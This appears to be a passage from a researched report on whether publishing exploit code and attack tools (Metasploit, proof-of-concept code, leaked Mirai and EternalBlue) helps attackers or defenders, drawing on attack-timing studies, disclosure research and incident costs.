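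The data also don't show how many attacks would have succeeded against a real computer. Microsoft had patched the Windows flaw early in 2004, well before the Metasploit release that coincided with the burst, so those 230 machines could have compromised only unpatched systems. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute later examined the timing of attacks on a far larger set of vulnerabilities with published exploit code.

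The decoys could not record attacks on browsers, Flash or Java. Moore told TechTarget that nearly all of Metasploit's recent exploits for these had first turned up in real attacks, and that developers had then made clean versions. If so, the criminals who discovered those flaws gained nothing from Metasploit, but publication gave everyone else the same attacks.

### What defenders did with it

Defenders could also use the laboratory method from the 2007 study. Intrusion detection systems compare network traffic with patterns of known attacks, and anyone who could download Metasploit could run an exploit in isolation, record its traffic and write a rule to recognize it. Hutchins and colleagues' point about reused tools applies here, since many people running the same module leave much the same trace. Attackers could change the module, and Metasploit included functions for avoiding detection,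 so a rule was most useful against people who ran the module unchanged and without those functions.

Administrators could also use an exploit as a test. Scanners produce long lists of possible flaws, some of them wrong. Moore told Roberts that a company paying for such an assessment should expect proof, and that running the exploit provides it. Running it again after patching shows whether the patch worked. He was wary of recommending this to ordinary staff because many employers forbade such programs. Mike Rothman, an analyst quoted by TechTarget, thought Metasploit had raised the standard of defense "for the people that care" but had also made successful attacks easier for many criminals. The benefit depended on having someone to run the test, as Slayton's account of the offense-defense balance would predict.

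Changes to Windows reached even owners who did not test their systems. In 2004 Microsoft turned on the Windows firewall by default, which kept strangers from reaching many vulnerable services. The same year it introduced Data Execution Prevention (DEP), which stops a computer from running code from memory meant for data. In 2006 it added Address Space Layout Randomization (ASLR), which places programs at unpredictable positions in memory. Microsoft's *Software defense* (2013) explains that an attacker who gains control of a program must still direct it to useful code at a known address. DEP blocks much of the code an attacker might supply, and ASLR hides the addresses of the code already there. ASLR was most effective against exploits that relied on fixed addresses, the kind Moore had complained about in 2003.

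Unlike a patch, which removes one flaw, these protections make whole classes of flaw harder to use, including flaws nobody has reported. They lower attackers' success rate against systems whose owners have only installed a recent version of Windows. Microsoft reported that attackers used 70% fewer remotely exploitable flaws in its products in 2013 than in 2010, and gave DEP and ASLR as the likely reason. The company was judging its own work, and it counted flaws rather than victims. Dumitraș (2014), in *Exploited Vulnerabilities and Exercised Attack Surfaces*, noted that researchers had so far found it difficult to measure whether such protections reduced attacks.

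Microsoft had good reason to add these defenses even without Metasploit, because internet worms had been spreading through Windows flaws for years. But one of the people who worked on them, Matt Miller, came from Metasploit. He joined Moore's project in 2004, wrote much of its payload code, and later moved to Microsoft. PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far* reports that he presented the company's work on making flaws harder to exploit.

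### Germany's law against hacking tools

Germany tried to restrict the tools. Section 202c of its criminal code took effect in August 2007 and set a penalty of up to a year in prison for preparing to spy on data by making, obtaining or distributing programs "whose purpose" is to commit that offense. The government argued that hacking tools were dangerous because anyone could download them anonymously and use them easily. Security companies could not tell whether their work had become a crime. *Hacker-Paragraph* (2007), a note by the law firm Feil Rechtsanwälte, describes how the magazine TecChannel tested how far the wording might reach by filing a criminal complaint against the BSI, the government's information security agency, for promoting a password cracker.

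The Federal Constitutional Court narrowed the law in May 2009. In *2 BvR 2233/07* (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2009), it declined to hear complaints from the head of a testing company, a computer science professor and a Linux user because the law did not cover what they did. A program falls under section 202c only if its developer made or modified it to commit such crimes and that intention shows, for example in its design or advertising. Being suitable for crime is not enough, so the offense does not cover tools with legitimate uses. A tester working with the owner's consent may even obtain software that criminals wrote for criminals.

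Rasch (2009), in *German hacker-tool law snares...no-one*, found no prosecutions under the law in nearly two years. Several companies had announced that they were leaving Germany, and the tools had continued to spread as before. Most of them, including Metasploit, were available from servers abroad, so a ban in one country was unlikely to keep them from intruders.

Section 202c is still in force. *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Germany's computer science society, argues that it mainly deters well-meaning researchers, and that fear of prosecution leads volunteers to report flaws through intermediaries instead of directly to the companies. The society has opposed the section since 2007. The paper's main example of a conviction, a programmer who uncovered a flaw at the company Modern Solution, does not fit its argument well. The paper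 attributes the conviction to section 202c, but heise online's *CCC* attributes it to section 202a, which punishes unauthorized access whatever tool the person used.

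## Exploit code published for known vulnerabilities

Researchers also publish exploit code outside Metasploit, usually as a single program for a single flaw. Much of it is proof-of-concept code, written to demonstrate that a vulnerability is real, and it may need changes before it works against someone else's system. The seventh volume of *Prioritization to Prediction* (Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute, 2021) is the largest direct test of the effects of published exploit code. It covers almost 60,000 vulnerabilities and the repair records of nearly 500 organizations.

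Kenna, which sells software that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, paid for the study and supplied the data. Cyentia, a research firm, did the analysis. The study covered the 59,695 vulnerabilities added between 2017 and 2020 to CVE, MITRE's public list of known flaws. Scans of about 13 million machines showed when their owners fixed the flaws. Evidence of attacks came from Kenna's intelligence sources and from Fortinet, whose security devices recognize hostile traffic on customers' networks. A vulnerability therefore counted as exploited if somebody had tried to use it, whether or not the attempt succeeded.

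### How often attackers used flaws with public code

Exploit code was public for 6.5% of the vulnerabilities, attackers had exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. Attackers therefore exploited 20% of the vulnerabilities with public code and about 2.6% of those without it, so the risk was nearly eight times as high when code was public. Even so, 80% of the vulnerabilities with public code had no recorded attacks, and nearly two-thirds of the exploited ones had no public code.

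The series' first volume reported very different totals for 1999 to 2017: 22.4% of flaws had published exploit code, 1.8% had been exploited, and 1.2% fell into both groups. So 5.4% of flaws with published code had been exploited, against 0.8% of those without, a ratio of about seven. Cyentia later added sources of attack data, which raised the share of flaws counted as exploited, but the ratio hardly changed.

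Among exploited vulnerabilities, those with public code drew nearly 15 times as much attack activity as the others, across six times as many organizations. If that multiple is an average per vulnerability, as Cyentia's chart labels it, the 130 flaws with code received roughly 89% of all recorded activity. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* reported that about two-thirds of exploitations involved no published code. That figure counts exploited vulnerabilities, and the ones without published code received a far smaller share of the attack activity.

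### Three explanations for earlier attacks

In the previous volume, Cyentia found that exploitation ran 47 days ahead of its usual schedule when someone published exploit code before a patch existed. With more data, the average gap grew to 98 days, with a median of 90. Cyentia warned against relying on the exact figure, because the two curves kept separating and a longer study would have found a larger gap. The figure also depends on Cyentia's choice to count from the day of the patch. If a vendor took three months longer to write a patch, that alone would produce a gap of about the same size, even if attackers had started on the same day.

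Publishing exploit code before a patch might still help defenders if it prompted owners to repair their systems sooner. In the first year, however, owners took an average of 63 days to repair flaws whose code came out before the patch, and 53 days when the patch came first. They took 112 days to repair half of the first group and 97 days to repair half of the second. Cyentia rejected the idea that early code speeds repair, and these figures don't support that idea. They are only weak evidence that early code slows repair, because the count began when a flaw joined the CVE list and could include days before a patch was available.

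Kenna and Cyentia went further and concluded that early exploit code does little to speed up the release of patches. But they had measured when owners installed patches, not when vendors wrote them. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus and found that disclosure makes vendors release patches faster. It studied the disclosure of flaws, which need not include publishing code, but it identifies a benefit that the Kenna data could not show.

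Defenders might also be noticing attacks earlier without the attacks starting any earlier, since public exploit code helps security companies write detection rules, or signatures. Cyentia therefore looked for a spike in recorded attacks on the day a signature went into use, which would suggest that attacks had been under way unseen. For 17% of exploited vulnerabilities, the first recorded attack came on that day. But Cyentia rejected this explanation too, because less than 0.2% of all exploitation activity fell on that day and signatures tended to arrive sooner when the patch preceded the exploit code.

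The 0.2% figure is weak evidence. Detections spread evenly over two years would put about 0.14% on any one day, so steady attacks that the sensors had previously missed could also produce a share just under 0.2%. The 17% figure is more informative, and suggests that for about one exploited flaw in six, attacks began before the sensors could detect them. The finding that signatures tended to come later when exploit code was published early is better evidence against the idea that publishing code helps defenders detect attacks.

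Cyentia could not reject the remaining hypothesis, that early code leads to earlier exploitation and so helps attackers. The 98-day gap and the 15-fold difference in activity supported it. The 15-fold difference compares flaws with and without public code, regardless of when they were patched. On that basis, Kenna and Cyentia suggested that publishing exploit code at any time may help attackers more than defenders.

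### How much of the difference the code caused

The invented numbers below match Kenna's base rates exactly, even though publishing exploit code has no effect in this example. This is possible because researchers and attackers favor the same flaws. Attackers exploit half of the attractive flaws and a little over 1% of the rest, whether or not exploit code is public.

| Invented group | Vulnerabilities | With public code | Exploited | Both |
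|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive to everyone | 500 | 250 | 250 | 125 |
| All others | 9,500 | 400 | 120 | 5 |
| Total | 10,000 | 650 | 370 | 130 |

Real vulnerabilities surely don't divide this neatly, and published code probably does cause some attacks, but the contrast between 20% and 2.6% doesn't show how many. Cyentia repeated the activity comparison using only flaws that let an attacker run code on a remote machine, partly because many simpler flaws need no exploit code. In this more uniform group, the difference grew from 15 times to nearly 30. This is some evidence that selection isn't the whole explanation, although the group still mixes obscure programs with popular ones.

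The sensors may also be better at detecting attacks that use public code. If signature writers work from that code, their devices will recognize copies of it more reliably than a private exploit for another flaw. Some public code is also published after attacks, as Moore said of Metasploit's browser exploits, so the attacks may have come before the code rather than after it, as the comparison suggests.

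Kenna had a commercial interest in the result, since the study advises companies to track exploit publication and set priorities accordingly, which is close to what Kenna sells. A Cyentia Institute post about the previous volume discloses another bias. Its author had coined the phrase "Narcissistic Vulnerability Pimps" in 2010 for researchers who released flaws without regard for the consequences, though he said he would change his mind if the evidence required it. Kenna's chief technology officer, Ed Bellis, told Help Net Security that the research "should remove any doubt." The research leaves doubt about cause, but for a company choosing which patch to install first, a 20% chance of attack is a good reason to hurry whatever the explanation.

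The same study found a less alarming pattern across all exploited vulnerabilities. Throughout the two years after publication, owners had completed a larger share of their repairs than attackers had of their activity. Cyentia considered this average more theoretical than practical because results differed so much between products. Owners fixed half of the flaws in Google and Microsoft products in about 22 days, but took about 900 days for Linux and SAP. Repair stayed ahead of exploitation in all 24 months for Google and Microsoft, but in only three for Siemens and WordPress.

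The pace of attacks varied far less between vendors than the pace of repair did. Cyentia took this to mean that exploitation is mostly "random and constant," the work of people who scan the whole internet and use whatever weakness they find. But averaging many flaws together would also smooth out short bursts of attacks, as Cyentia partly acknowledges. If Cyentia is right, published code mainly adds attempted attacks on weak targets, and the automatic updates that Google and Microsoft use are an effective defense.

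### Comparing ways of announcing a flaw

*The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013) compared 532 vulnerabilities that had appeared on a public forum such as the BugTraq mailing list with 669 that had gone only through bodies such as CERT/CC, which warn the vendor first and usually hold back the announcement until a patch is ready or 45 to 180 days have passed. The study used alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 clients of an American security company during 2006 and 2007. All 1,201 flaws eventually became public, and the researchers adjusted for how hard each was to exploit, what damage it allowed and whether a patch existed.

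Attacks on the immediately disclosed flaws spread about 12 days sooner and reached slightly more firms. On any given day, a firm that had not yet been attacked was also more likely to see its first attack. Ransbotham and Mitra put this increase at 49.7%, but that is the raw coefficient from a logarithmic model and converts to about 64%. The total volume of attacks was 3.6% lower. Mitra and Ransbotham's 2015 article, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, found no effect on total volume and reported that immediate disclosure made more difference when many other vulnerabilities were coming out.

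In *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*, a 2016 article for the LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra explained that attacks on immediately disclosed flaws start and end sooner. They believe that publicity starts a race in which security companies hurry to put countermeasures in place, and attackers then move on. They inferred the countermeasures from the attackers' departure rather than observing them. Attackers who started earlier might also have run out of targets earlier.

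Ransbotham and Mitra's result is hard to reconcile with the reading of Kenna's data that publishing exploit code multiplies attacks fifteenfold. One reason for the difference is that they studied the disclosure of flaws, and a flaw can appear on a mailing list without any working code. The other is that the flaws they compared were more alike. Their method would also tend to hide real differences, because it counted a flaw as immediately disclosed if it had ever appeared on a public forum, even if CERT/CC had heard of it first. In addition, the firms they studied were paying for protection, and they thought it possible, perhaps likely, that attackers turned to firms without it.

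Ransbotham and Mitra also found that firms were almost three times as likely to see a first attack on a given day if a detection signature was available when the flaw became public. They concluded that attackers learn from signatures, but a system with the signature is also better able to raise an alert. Flaws that passed through private markets, where companies buy vulnerabilities from their finders and warn the vendor, carried about a fifth of the usual first-attack risk. That is the most favorable evidence here for restricted release, though the buyers chose which flaws to buy.

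According to *Security* (2018), a paper on reducing the number of defenses a system runs, Bilge and Dumitraș found that a typical zero-day attack went on for 312 days before the flaw was disclosed, and that the volume of attacks then rose by up to 100,000 times. They had found fewer than twenty such flaws, and two of them accounted for nearly all of some two million attacks, according to *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018). Secrecy had limited the use of these flaws to a few attackers for most of a year, but their victims had no way to protect themselves.

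### Attackers who keep using old exploits

If attackers wanted every new exploit, each publication would add to the danger. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, argued that most don't. Their model concerns people who attack large numbers of ordinary systems for profit. Such an attacker pays once to develop an exploit and then earns from it, less and less as owners install patches. Building the next exploit makes sense only when the old one no longer pays well enough. The best time to switch is

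T* = (1/δ) × ln[ C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × M ]

where C is the cost of the new exploit, r the revenue from each compromised system, M the number of additional systems the exploit could reach, λ the rate at which owners patch and δ the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. A high cost delays the switch. A large number of new victims brings it forward. An exploit that reaches only systems the attacker can already enter adds nothing to M, so the attacker has little reason to bother with it.

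The researchers tested this on Symantec's records of attacks against more than a million computers, tracking each for up to three years. Two attacks on similar systems 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit about 20% of the time. The later attack was more likely to use a new vulnerability than the old one only after about 800 days. The earlier *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015) estimated that an exploit lasts about two years and found that a single vulnerability accounted for the great majority of attacks on each software version.

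The one clear exception involved Internet Explorer 7, where attackers used two exploits against the same version. The public code for one was a rearrangement of the code for the other, with different variable names, so the additional exploit took almost no extra work. This fits the model and shows how publication can matter, since free code lowers C. Published code should make the most difference when it is reliable, easy to adapt and opens systems that attackers could not already enter, and very little when many exploits already exist for an old version of a program.

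Attackers' slowness could have other causes. Allodi and colleagues considered that the small number of skilled exploit writers might lack the time, but thought competition in the criminal markets made this unlikely. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) studied one such market, where half of the new exploits arrived at intervals of about six months. The sellers were getting faster, however, and the Symantec data dates from 2013 or earlier. The model also leaves out attackers, such as spies, who pursue a particular victim and can afford their own exploit.

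### The Exchange code that GitHub removed

On 2 March 2021, Microsoft announced that a Chinese group was using four zero-days to break into Exchange, its email server software, and released patches. Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities* reports that the attacks began in January and that at least ten state-backed or similarly capable groups had joined in. A week after the patches came out, an estimated 125,000 servers were still unpatched.

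On 10 March, the Vietnamese researcher Nguyen Jang posted exploit code on GitHub, a software-sharing site owned by Microsoft. The code combined two of the flaws and worked after some adjustments. GitHub removed it within hours, citing a rule against exploit code for recently disclosed vulnerabilities under active attack. Jang told Vice in *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on GitHub* that he wanted to give server owners a last chance to patch "before everything go burning". He didn't object to the removal.

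Dave Kennedy, founder of the security firm TrustedSec, was appalled that Microsoft would remove a researcher's exploit code from GitHub, which it owns, when the Microsoft product it targeted already had a patch. Tavis Ormandy of Google's Project Zero, which routinely publishes such code, regretted that nobody can share tools with professionals without also sharing them with attackers, but thought the benefits outweighed the harm. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at Kryptos Logic, replied to Kennedy that more than 50,000 servers were still unpatched and called the release reckless. He doubted that Microsoft had been involved in the removal, since GitHub had removed code aimed at other companies' products before.

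In CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher's Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security argued that public code can push organizations to patch, while other analysts replied that some small organizations lack the staff to patch quickly. Matt Graeber of Red Canary suggested that researchers study the exploit privately and publish only advice on defense. This would have kept much of the benefit for owners who could act on the advice, but it would not have given administrators a way to test their own servers.

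Kenna's argument against publishing before the patch does not apply here, because the patch had already been out for eight days. The code did not help groups that had already broken in. It could only help criminals who lacked their own exploit attack owners who had not patched in the first week. The removal is a poor test of whether withholding code protects such owners, because copies stayed available on archive sites.

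GitHub then rewrote its rules. SecurityWeek reported that researchers complained about a first draft, even though the draft welcomed code posted for security research. GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) announced the final version that June. The new rules explicitly allow exploit code that has both defensive and criminal uses, and they give authors a right of appeal. GitHub may still restrict such code when attackers are using the site itself to deliver it in a widespread campaign. Its current rules describe these restrictions as rare and, where feasible, temporary. GitHub usually puts the code behind a login and removes it only as a last resort.

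### React2Shell

The gap between patch and attack was much shorter for React2Shell, a flaw in a popular open-source library for building websites. The flaw let a stranger run code on a server with a single web request and no password. The library's maker had prepared the fix with cloud companies in advance and released it on 3 December 2025, the day the flaw became public. This was the kind of coordinated disclosure that Kenna and Cyentia recommend.

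Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports scanning and attempted attacks within hours. Techzine's *React2Shell exploited hours after discovery* reports that Amazon saw two groups linked to the Chinese state trying to exploit the flaw in the same period, using public proof-of-concept code. *CVE-2025-55182*, Godinho's report for the security company Bitsight, dates the first probing to 4 December and the first exploitation attempts to 5 December, and estimates that over half of the exposed systems were vulnerable. The dates probably differ because each company's sensors could see different activity.

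*React2Shell Reflections* (Jones, 2026) reports that working exploit code was public within 30 hours of the patch for React2Shell. Jones's company, Darktrace, then set up a decoy, and an attack reached it within two minutes. Some of the earliest attempted attacks may have used code that did not yet work, or exploits that attackers had built themselves by studying the patch.

Attempts to exploit React2Shell rose sharply after a Metasploit module came out, according to SecurityWeek's *Cryptominers, Reverse Shells Dropped in Recent React2Shell Attacks*. The monitoring company GreyNoise later counted more than 1.4 million attempts in a week, but two internet addresses sent most of them, so the total mostly reflects how often a few machines repeated the attack. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's national response team, JPCERT/CC, has firmer evidence of harm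 to one victim. Several attackers broke in within a short time of each other, and one result was a defaced website.

Although attackers exploited React2Shell quickly, the case fits the work-averse model, in which attackers have no reason to wait when an exploit takes little effort and reaches many machines. The flaw was easy to exploit, free code soon made it even easier, and many servers were vulnerable.

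In SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, Douglas McKee of Rapid7, which owns Metasploit, reached the opposite conclusion to Kenna's. He accepted that attackers had used public code to hit more than 50 organizations within hours and that unskilled attackers benefit from it. But he argued that capable groups write their own exploits anyway, and that defenders can now give published code to an AI model and have detection rules within seconds. The rules may well arrive that fast, but they protect an organization only if it, or a company it pays, runs security tools that can use them. A React server without such tools still needs the patch.

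## Leaked attack code: Mirai and EternalBlue

The people who published SATAN, Metasploit and proof-of-concept code said that defenders would benefit. The releases of Mirai in 2016 and EternalBlue in 2017 had no such purpose. Mirai's creator posted its source code on a criminal forum as he was leaving the business, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue after stealing it from the US National Security Agency (NSA).

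### How Mirai spread

Mirai took over cameras, video recorders and home routers and combined them into botnets, which are large groups of hijacked devices under one person's control. Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, three Americans aged about 20, created it in the summer of 2016. Each infected device contacted random internet addresses to find other devices that accepted remote logins, then tried a few user names and passwords from a built-in list of 62 pairs, mostly factory settings. If one worked, the operator's server installed Mirai on that device too. The operator could then order every device to send traffic to the same victim. This is a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which makes a website unreachable without breaking into it.

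In September 2016 the original botnet attacked the website of the journalist Brian Krebs with traffic peaking at 623 gigabits per second, about 35 times the average attack on his site. On 30 September Jha, using the name Anna-senpai, posted the source code. KrebsOnSecurity (2016) quoted him as saying that he had made his money and that people were now paying attention to such devices. He added that his botnet had shrunk from 380,000 devices to about 300,000 because internet providers had started cleaning up after the attack on Krebs. Krebs suspected that Jha wanted other people to have the code so that police would not find it only on its creators' computers. All three creators pleaded guilty in December 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*.

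### What happened after the code came out

Antonakakis, April and colleagues reconstructed Mirai's activity from August 2016 to February 2017 in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (USENIX Security, 2017). They monitored 4.7 million internet addresses and recognized Mirai's searches for vulnerable devices by a quirk in its messages. They collected 1,028 copies of the program from decoy devices and a public malware archive, and used records of internet name lookups to work out which control servers belonged together. The internet company Akamai ran software that posed as an infected device and logged the orders it received. Companies that had defended the victims supplied data on the attacks.

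Researchers saw Mirai scanning for new targets from 55.4 million IP addresses. Home devices change address often, so the researchers estimated the botnet's size from the number of devices scanning at the start of each hour.

| Time | Estimated infected devices |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2016, after 20 hours | 64,500 |
| September 2016, before the code came out | 200,000–300,000 |
| Late November 2016 | 600,000 |
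| Late February 2017 | about 100,000 |

The number of infections doubled in the two months after publication. The jump came from a new variant that began breaking into home routers through a software flaw on 26 November, not from guessing factory passwords. The attacks caused an outage at the German provider Deutsche Telekom, which could update its customers' routers remotely and soon patched them. By 10 December the newly infected European networks had fallen back down the rankings. Publication probably still helped the variant's author, who could add a new way of breaking in to a finished botnet program, much as Metasploit's contributors paired new exploits with existing payloads.

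Publishing Mirai's source code increased the number of its operators more clearly than the number of its victims. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers with no shared infrastructure, although one person may have run several. They also collected 48 new password lists between November and February. But the operators competed for much the same devices. Mirai removed rival software from each device it infected, and some operators used their botnets to attack each other's control servers. Until the router variant appeared, the number of infected devices stayed roughly where the first botnet had left it.

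Akamai's software recorded 15,194 attacks on 5,046 victims, many of them game servers. Antonakakis and colleagues thought the pattern resembled that of DDoS-for-hire services. These figures cannot show that publishing the code increased the number of attacks, because the recording began only three days earlier. The attack on Krebs, among the largest then on record, had already happened.

The best-known attack after the release overwhelmed Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, on 21 October 2016. It made Twitter, Netflix, PayPal and others unreachable or unreliable for hours. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016* says that a juvenile and others were trying to knock Sony's PlayStation Network offline. Sony put its lost net revenue at about $2.7 million. The botnet behind the attack was the busiest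 in the name-lookup records, yet the researchers saw no changes in its program during the study period, so its operators apparently succeeded with the released code largely unchanged.

They already had experience, though. The juvenile had been conspiring to run botnets since about 2015, and the group built its Mirai variant in September and October, so it may have started before the code was public. Criminals could also use Bashlight, an older program that guessed factory passwords too. The network company Level 3 told Krebs that Bashlight controlled nearly a million devices, though the company may have counted some devices more than once as their addresses changed. Mirai improved on Bashlight by searching faster and using a longer password list.

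By the end of February the number of infections had fallen to about a third of its September level. Telefónica's network in Colombia had lost 98.5% of its infected devices and Vietnam's VNPT 90.2%, which suggests that the providers intervened. Few owners of a hijacked camera would have noticed anything wrong. Restarting a camera removed Mirai, but constant scanning could reinfect it within minutes unless someone changed the password. On some models the manufacturer had built the password into the device, so nobody could change it.

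### EternalBlue, from patch to worm

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in SMBv1, an old Windows file-sharing protocol. Microsoft released a patch a month before the Shadow Brokers published the code.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft patches supported versions of Windows | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue and other NSA tools | 31 |
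| 12 May | WannaCry spreads worldwide | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya spreads from Ukraine | 105 |

Microsoft listed nine exploits from the April leak as already fixed, four of them by the March update, according to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft patches most NSA Windows exploits*. Three more worked only on products that Microsoft no longer supported. Fortune (2017) reported warnings that amateurs around the world would use the tools to cause havoc.

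WannaCry was ransomware that locked a computer's files and demanded payment, and a worm that copied itself from one machine to the next without anyone's help. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office. In England, it locked staff out of devices at 34 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts and at 595 general practices. Another 46 trusts reported disruption but no infections, some because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. NHS England estimated that hospitals cancelled about 19,500 appointments, and it identified at least 139 patients who lost an urgent appointment for suspected cancer. No trust reported harm to patients.

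The infected machines were weak targets. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national computer systems, had asked trusts to install the patch on 17 March and again on 28 April. It couldn't compel them to, and the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether they had. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. About 5% of NHS equipment ran Windows XP, which was too old to receive the March patch. Some of those XP systems were inside medical devices, such as MRI scanners, that hospitals couldn't update themselves. Well-managed firewalls would have kept WannaCry out of even unpatched networks.

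WannaCry might have done much more damage if a security researcher had not triggered a "kill switch" in the program on the evening of 12 May, which stopped it from locking new machines. The health department later put the cost to the NHS at £92 million, made up of £73 million for IT work and £19 million for lost output (Digital Health, 2018). This estimate is rough. Imperial College London's *NHS cyber-attacks could delay life-saving care and cost millions* says the estimate assumed a 1% disruption of all NHS services, including general practice, where nobody had collected data.

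Attackers can also use a patch to find a flaw, so someone might have built an exploit for this one without the leak. But no comparable outbreak occurred in the month between the patch and the leak, and WannaCry appeared four weeks after the leak. This sequence suggests that the leak mattered. The work-averse model of attackers helps explain why, since the leak gave them a free, reliable exploit that worked on a very large number of computers.

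### NotPetya and the patched computers

NotPetya entered through a tampered update to M.E.Doc, accounting software that most companies operating in Ukraine used for their taxes. It displayed a ransom demand but had no way to restore the files, so its purpose was to destroy them. The White House attributed it to the Russian military.

Once inside a network, it spread in two ways. It used EternalBlue against unpatched computers, and it stole logins from infected machines, with the help of the password extractor Mimikatz, and used them to enter other machines. The patch gave no protection against a valid login. Microsoft's *Overview of Petya, a rapid cyberattack* (2018) describes an organization that had patched 97% of its computers and still suffered infections throughout its network. At that rate, a company with 10,000 computers would have 300 unpatched, and any of them could supply a login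 that gave access to the rest.

The invented figures for weak and hard targets in the first section were based on treating every system as separate. When machines on a network share logins, one weak machine can make patched ones vulnerable too. Patching the last few computers therefore matters much more than it would if the systems were separate, and so does limiting what each login can open.

Microsoft found that stolen logins accounted for more of NotPetya's spread than the SMBv1 flaw did, probably because organizations had hurried to patch after WannaCry. If so, the leaked exploit contributed less to NotPetya than to WannaCry. But this comparison may understate the exploit's role. If EternalBlue captured an administrator's computer and the administrator's login then gave access to a thousand more, most of the spread would count as login theft.

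Figures for NotPetya's reach conflict. Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak* reports fewer than 20,000 infected machines, over 70% of them in Ukraine. Yet the shipping company Maersk alone reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Either Microsoft's data missed many infections or Maersk rebuilt many machines as a precaution.

The financial damage is better documented. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, identified eight listed companies that NotPetya hit directly. They reported about $1.8 billion in total costs, including $670 million at the drug maker Merck, $400 million at FedEx and $300 million at Maersk. The study compared the profits of these companies' customers with those of similar firms and estimated that the customers lost another $7.3 billion, four times as much. Customers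 with few alternative suppliers suffered most. The $1.8 billion understates the direct damage because the study left out firms in Ukraine and Russia and organizations without public accounts.

### Slow repairs

On the day WannaCry struck, Microsoft took what it called the "highly unusual step" of releasing the patch to everyone still using Windows XP, Windows 8 or Windows Server 2003. Microsoft's *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) explained that these versions were otherwise in "custom support only". The update came too late for machines that WannaCry had already locked, but it protected the rest from later attacks. It could not have helped most of the infected NHS devices, because a patch for those had been available since March.

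Microsoft also advised customers who couldn't patch to turn off SMBv1, a protocol it had discouraged for years. With the Windows releases of autumn 2017, it stopped including the SMBv1 server, which EternalBlue attacked, in new installations by default. Computers already in use could keep running SMBv1, and many owners relied on it to reach old printers and storage devices.

Later counts measured two different things: computers that made SMBv1 available to the internet, and computers that lacked the patch.

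| Time | Measure | Count |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Unpatched computers found by users of a free scanner | more than 50,000 |
| 2018 | Devices offering SMBv1 to the internet | 2.3 million |
| 2020 | Servers offering SMBv1 to the internet | 1.4 million |
| 2020 | Unpatched computers reachable from the internet | 6,844 |
| July 2022 | Unpatched computers reachable from the internet | 5,565 |

The first figure comes from Security Affairs' *Eternal Blues scanner allowed to find 50,000 EternalBlue-vulnerable host* and is not comparable with the rest, because administrators ran that scanner inside their own networks. One administrator found two vulnerable machines among almost 10,000. The 2018 estimate is from Juniper Networks, as quoted by SecurityWeek, and both 2020 counts come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Parting Shots* (2020). If the two 2020 searches are comparable, fewer than one in 200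 servers offering SMBv1 still lacked the patch, so counting every server that offers the protocol greatly exaggerates the danger.

The number of unpatched machines nevertheless fell by only about a fifth between the last two counts. Kopriva (2022), in *EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya*, noted that some of the remaining 5,565 were surely decoys, but that even if half were, thousands of systems would still be open to one of the most widely reported flaws ever. An internet search also misses unpatched computers behind a company's firewall, which NotPetya could reach.

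Nobody can count Mirai's potential victims in the same way. A scan can show that a camera accepts remote logins, but checking whether the factory password still works requires logging in to someone else's camera.

Lawmakers later passed laws on default passwords. California's law on connected devices took effect in January 2020, a little over three years after Jha posted the code. It requires reasonable security, and a device that people can log in to from outside its local network meets that standard if it has a unique password or makes the owner set a new one before first use. The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act went further in April 2024, seven and a half years after the release. Its rules ban passwords shared across a product line and require manufacturers to say how long they will provide security updates.

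These laws apply to new products, so cameras already installed keep their old passwords until someone replaces them. The laws also would not have stopped the variant behind Mirai's peak, which needed no password. Antonakakis and colleagues had called random default passwords only a first step because they expected attackers to turn to software flaws, and they also recommended automatic updates.

### Why attacks on weak targets cost so much

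In both episodes, attackers reached large numbers of machines whose owners had neglected a known weakness. The number of infected machines is a poor guide to the harm. WannaCry infected at least ten times as many computers as Microsoft counted for NotPetya, yet Merck alone lost several times as much to NotPetya as WannaCry was estimated to cost the entire NHS. The formula for yearly harm captures this difference as damage per success, which depends on what the program does after entry and on who relies on the machine.

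Much of the harm also fell on people who had not neglected their own security. Krebs and Dyn had professional protection, but Mirai could flood them with traffic from badly secured cameras elsewhere without breaking into their systems. The cameras' owners lost little, so they had little reason to fix them. Maersk's customers could not have patched Maersk's computers. Even if a release hardly changes the success rate of attacks on well-defended systems, it can therefore still expose those systems to traffic from weaker ones, or harm people who depend on the weaker ones.

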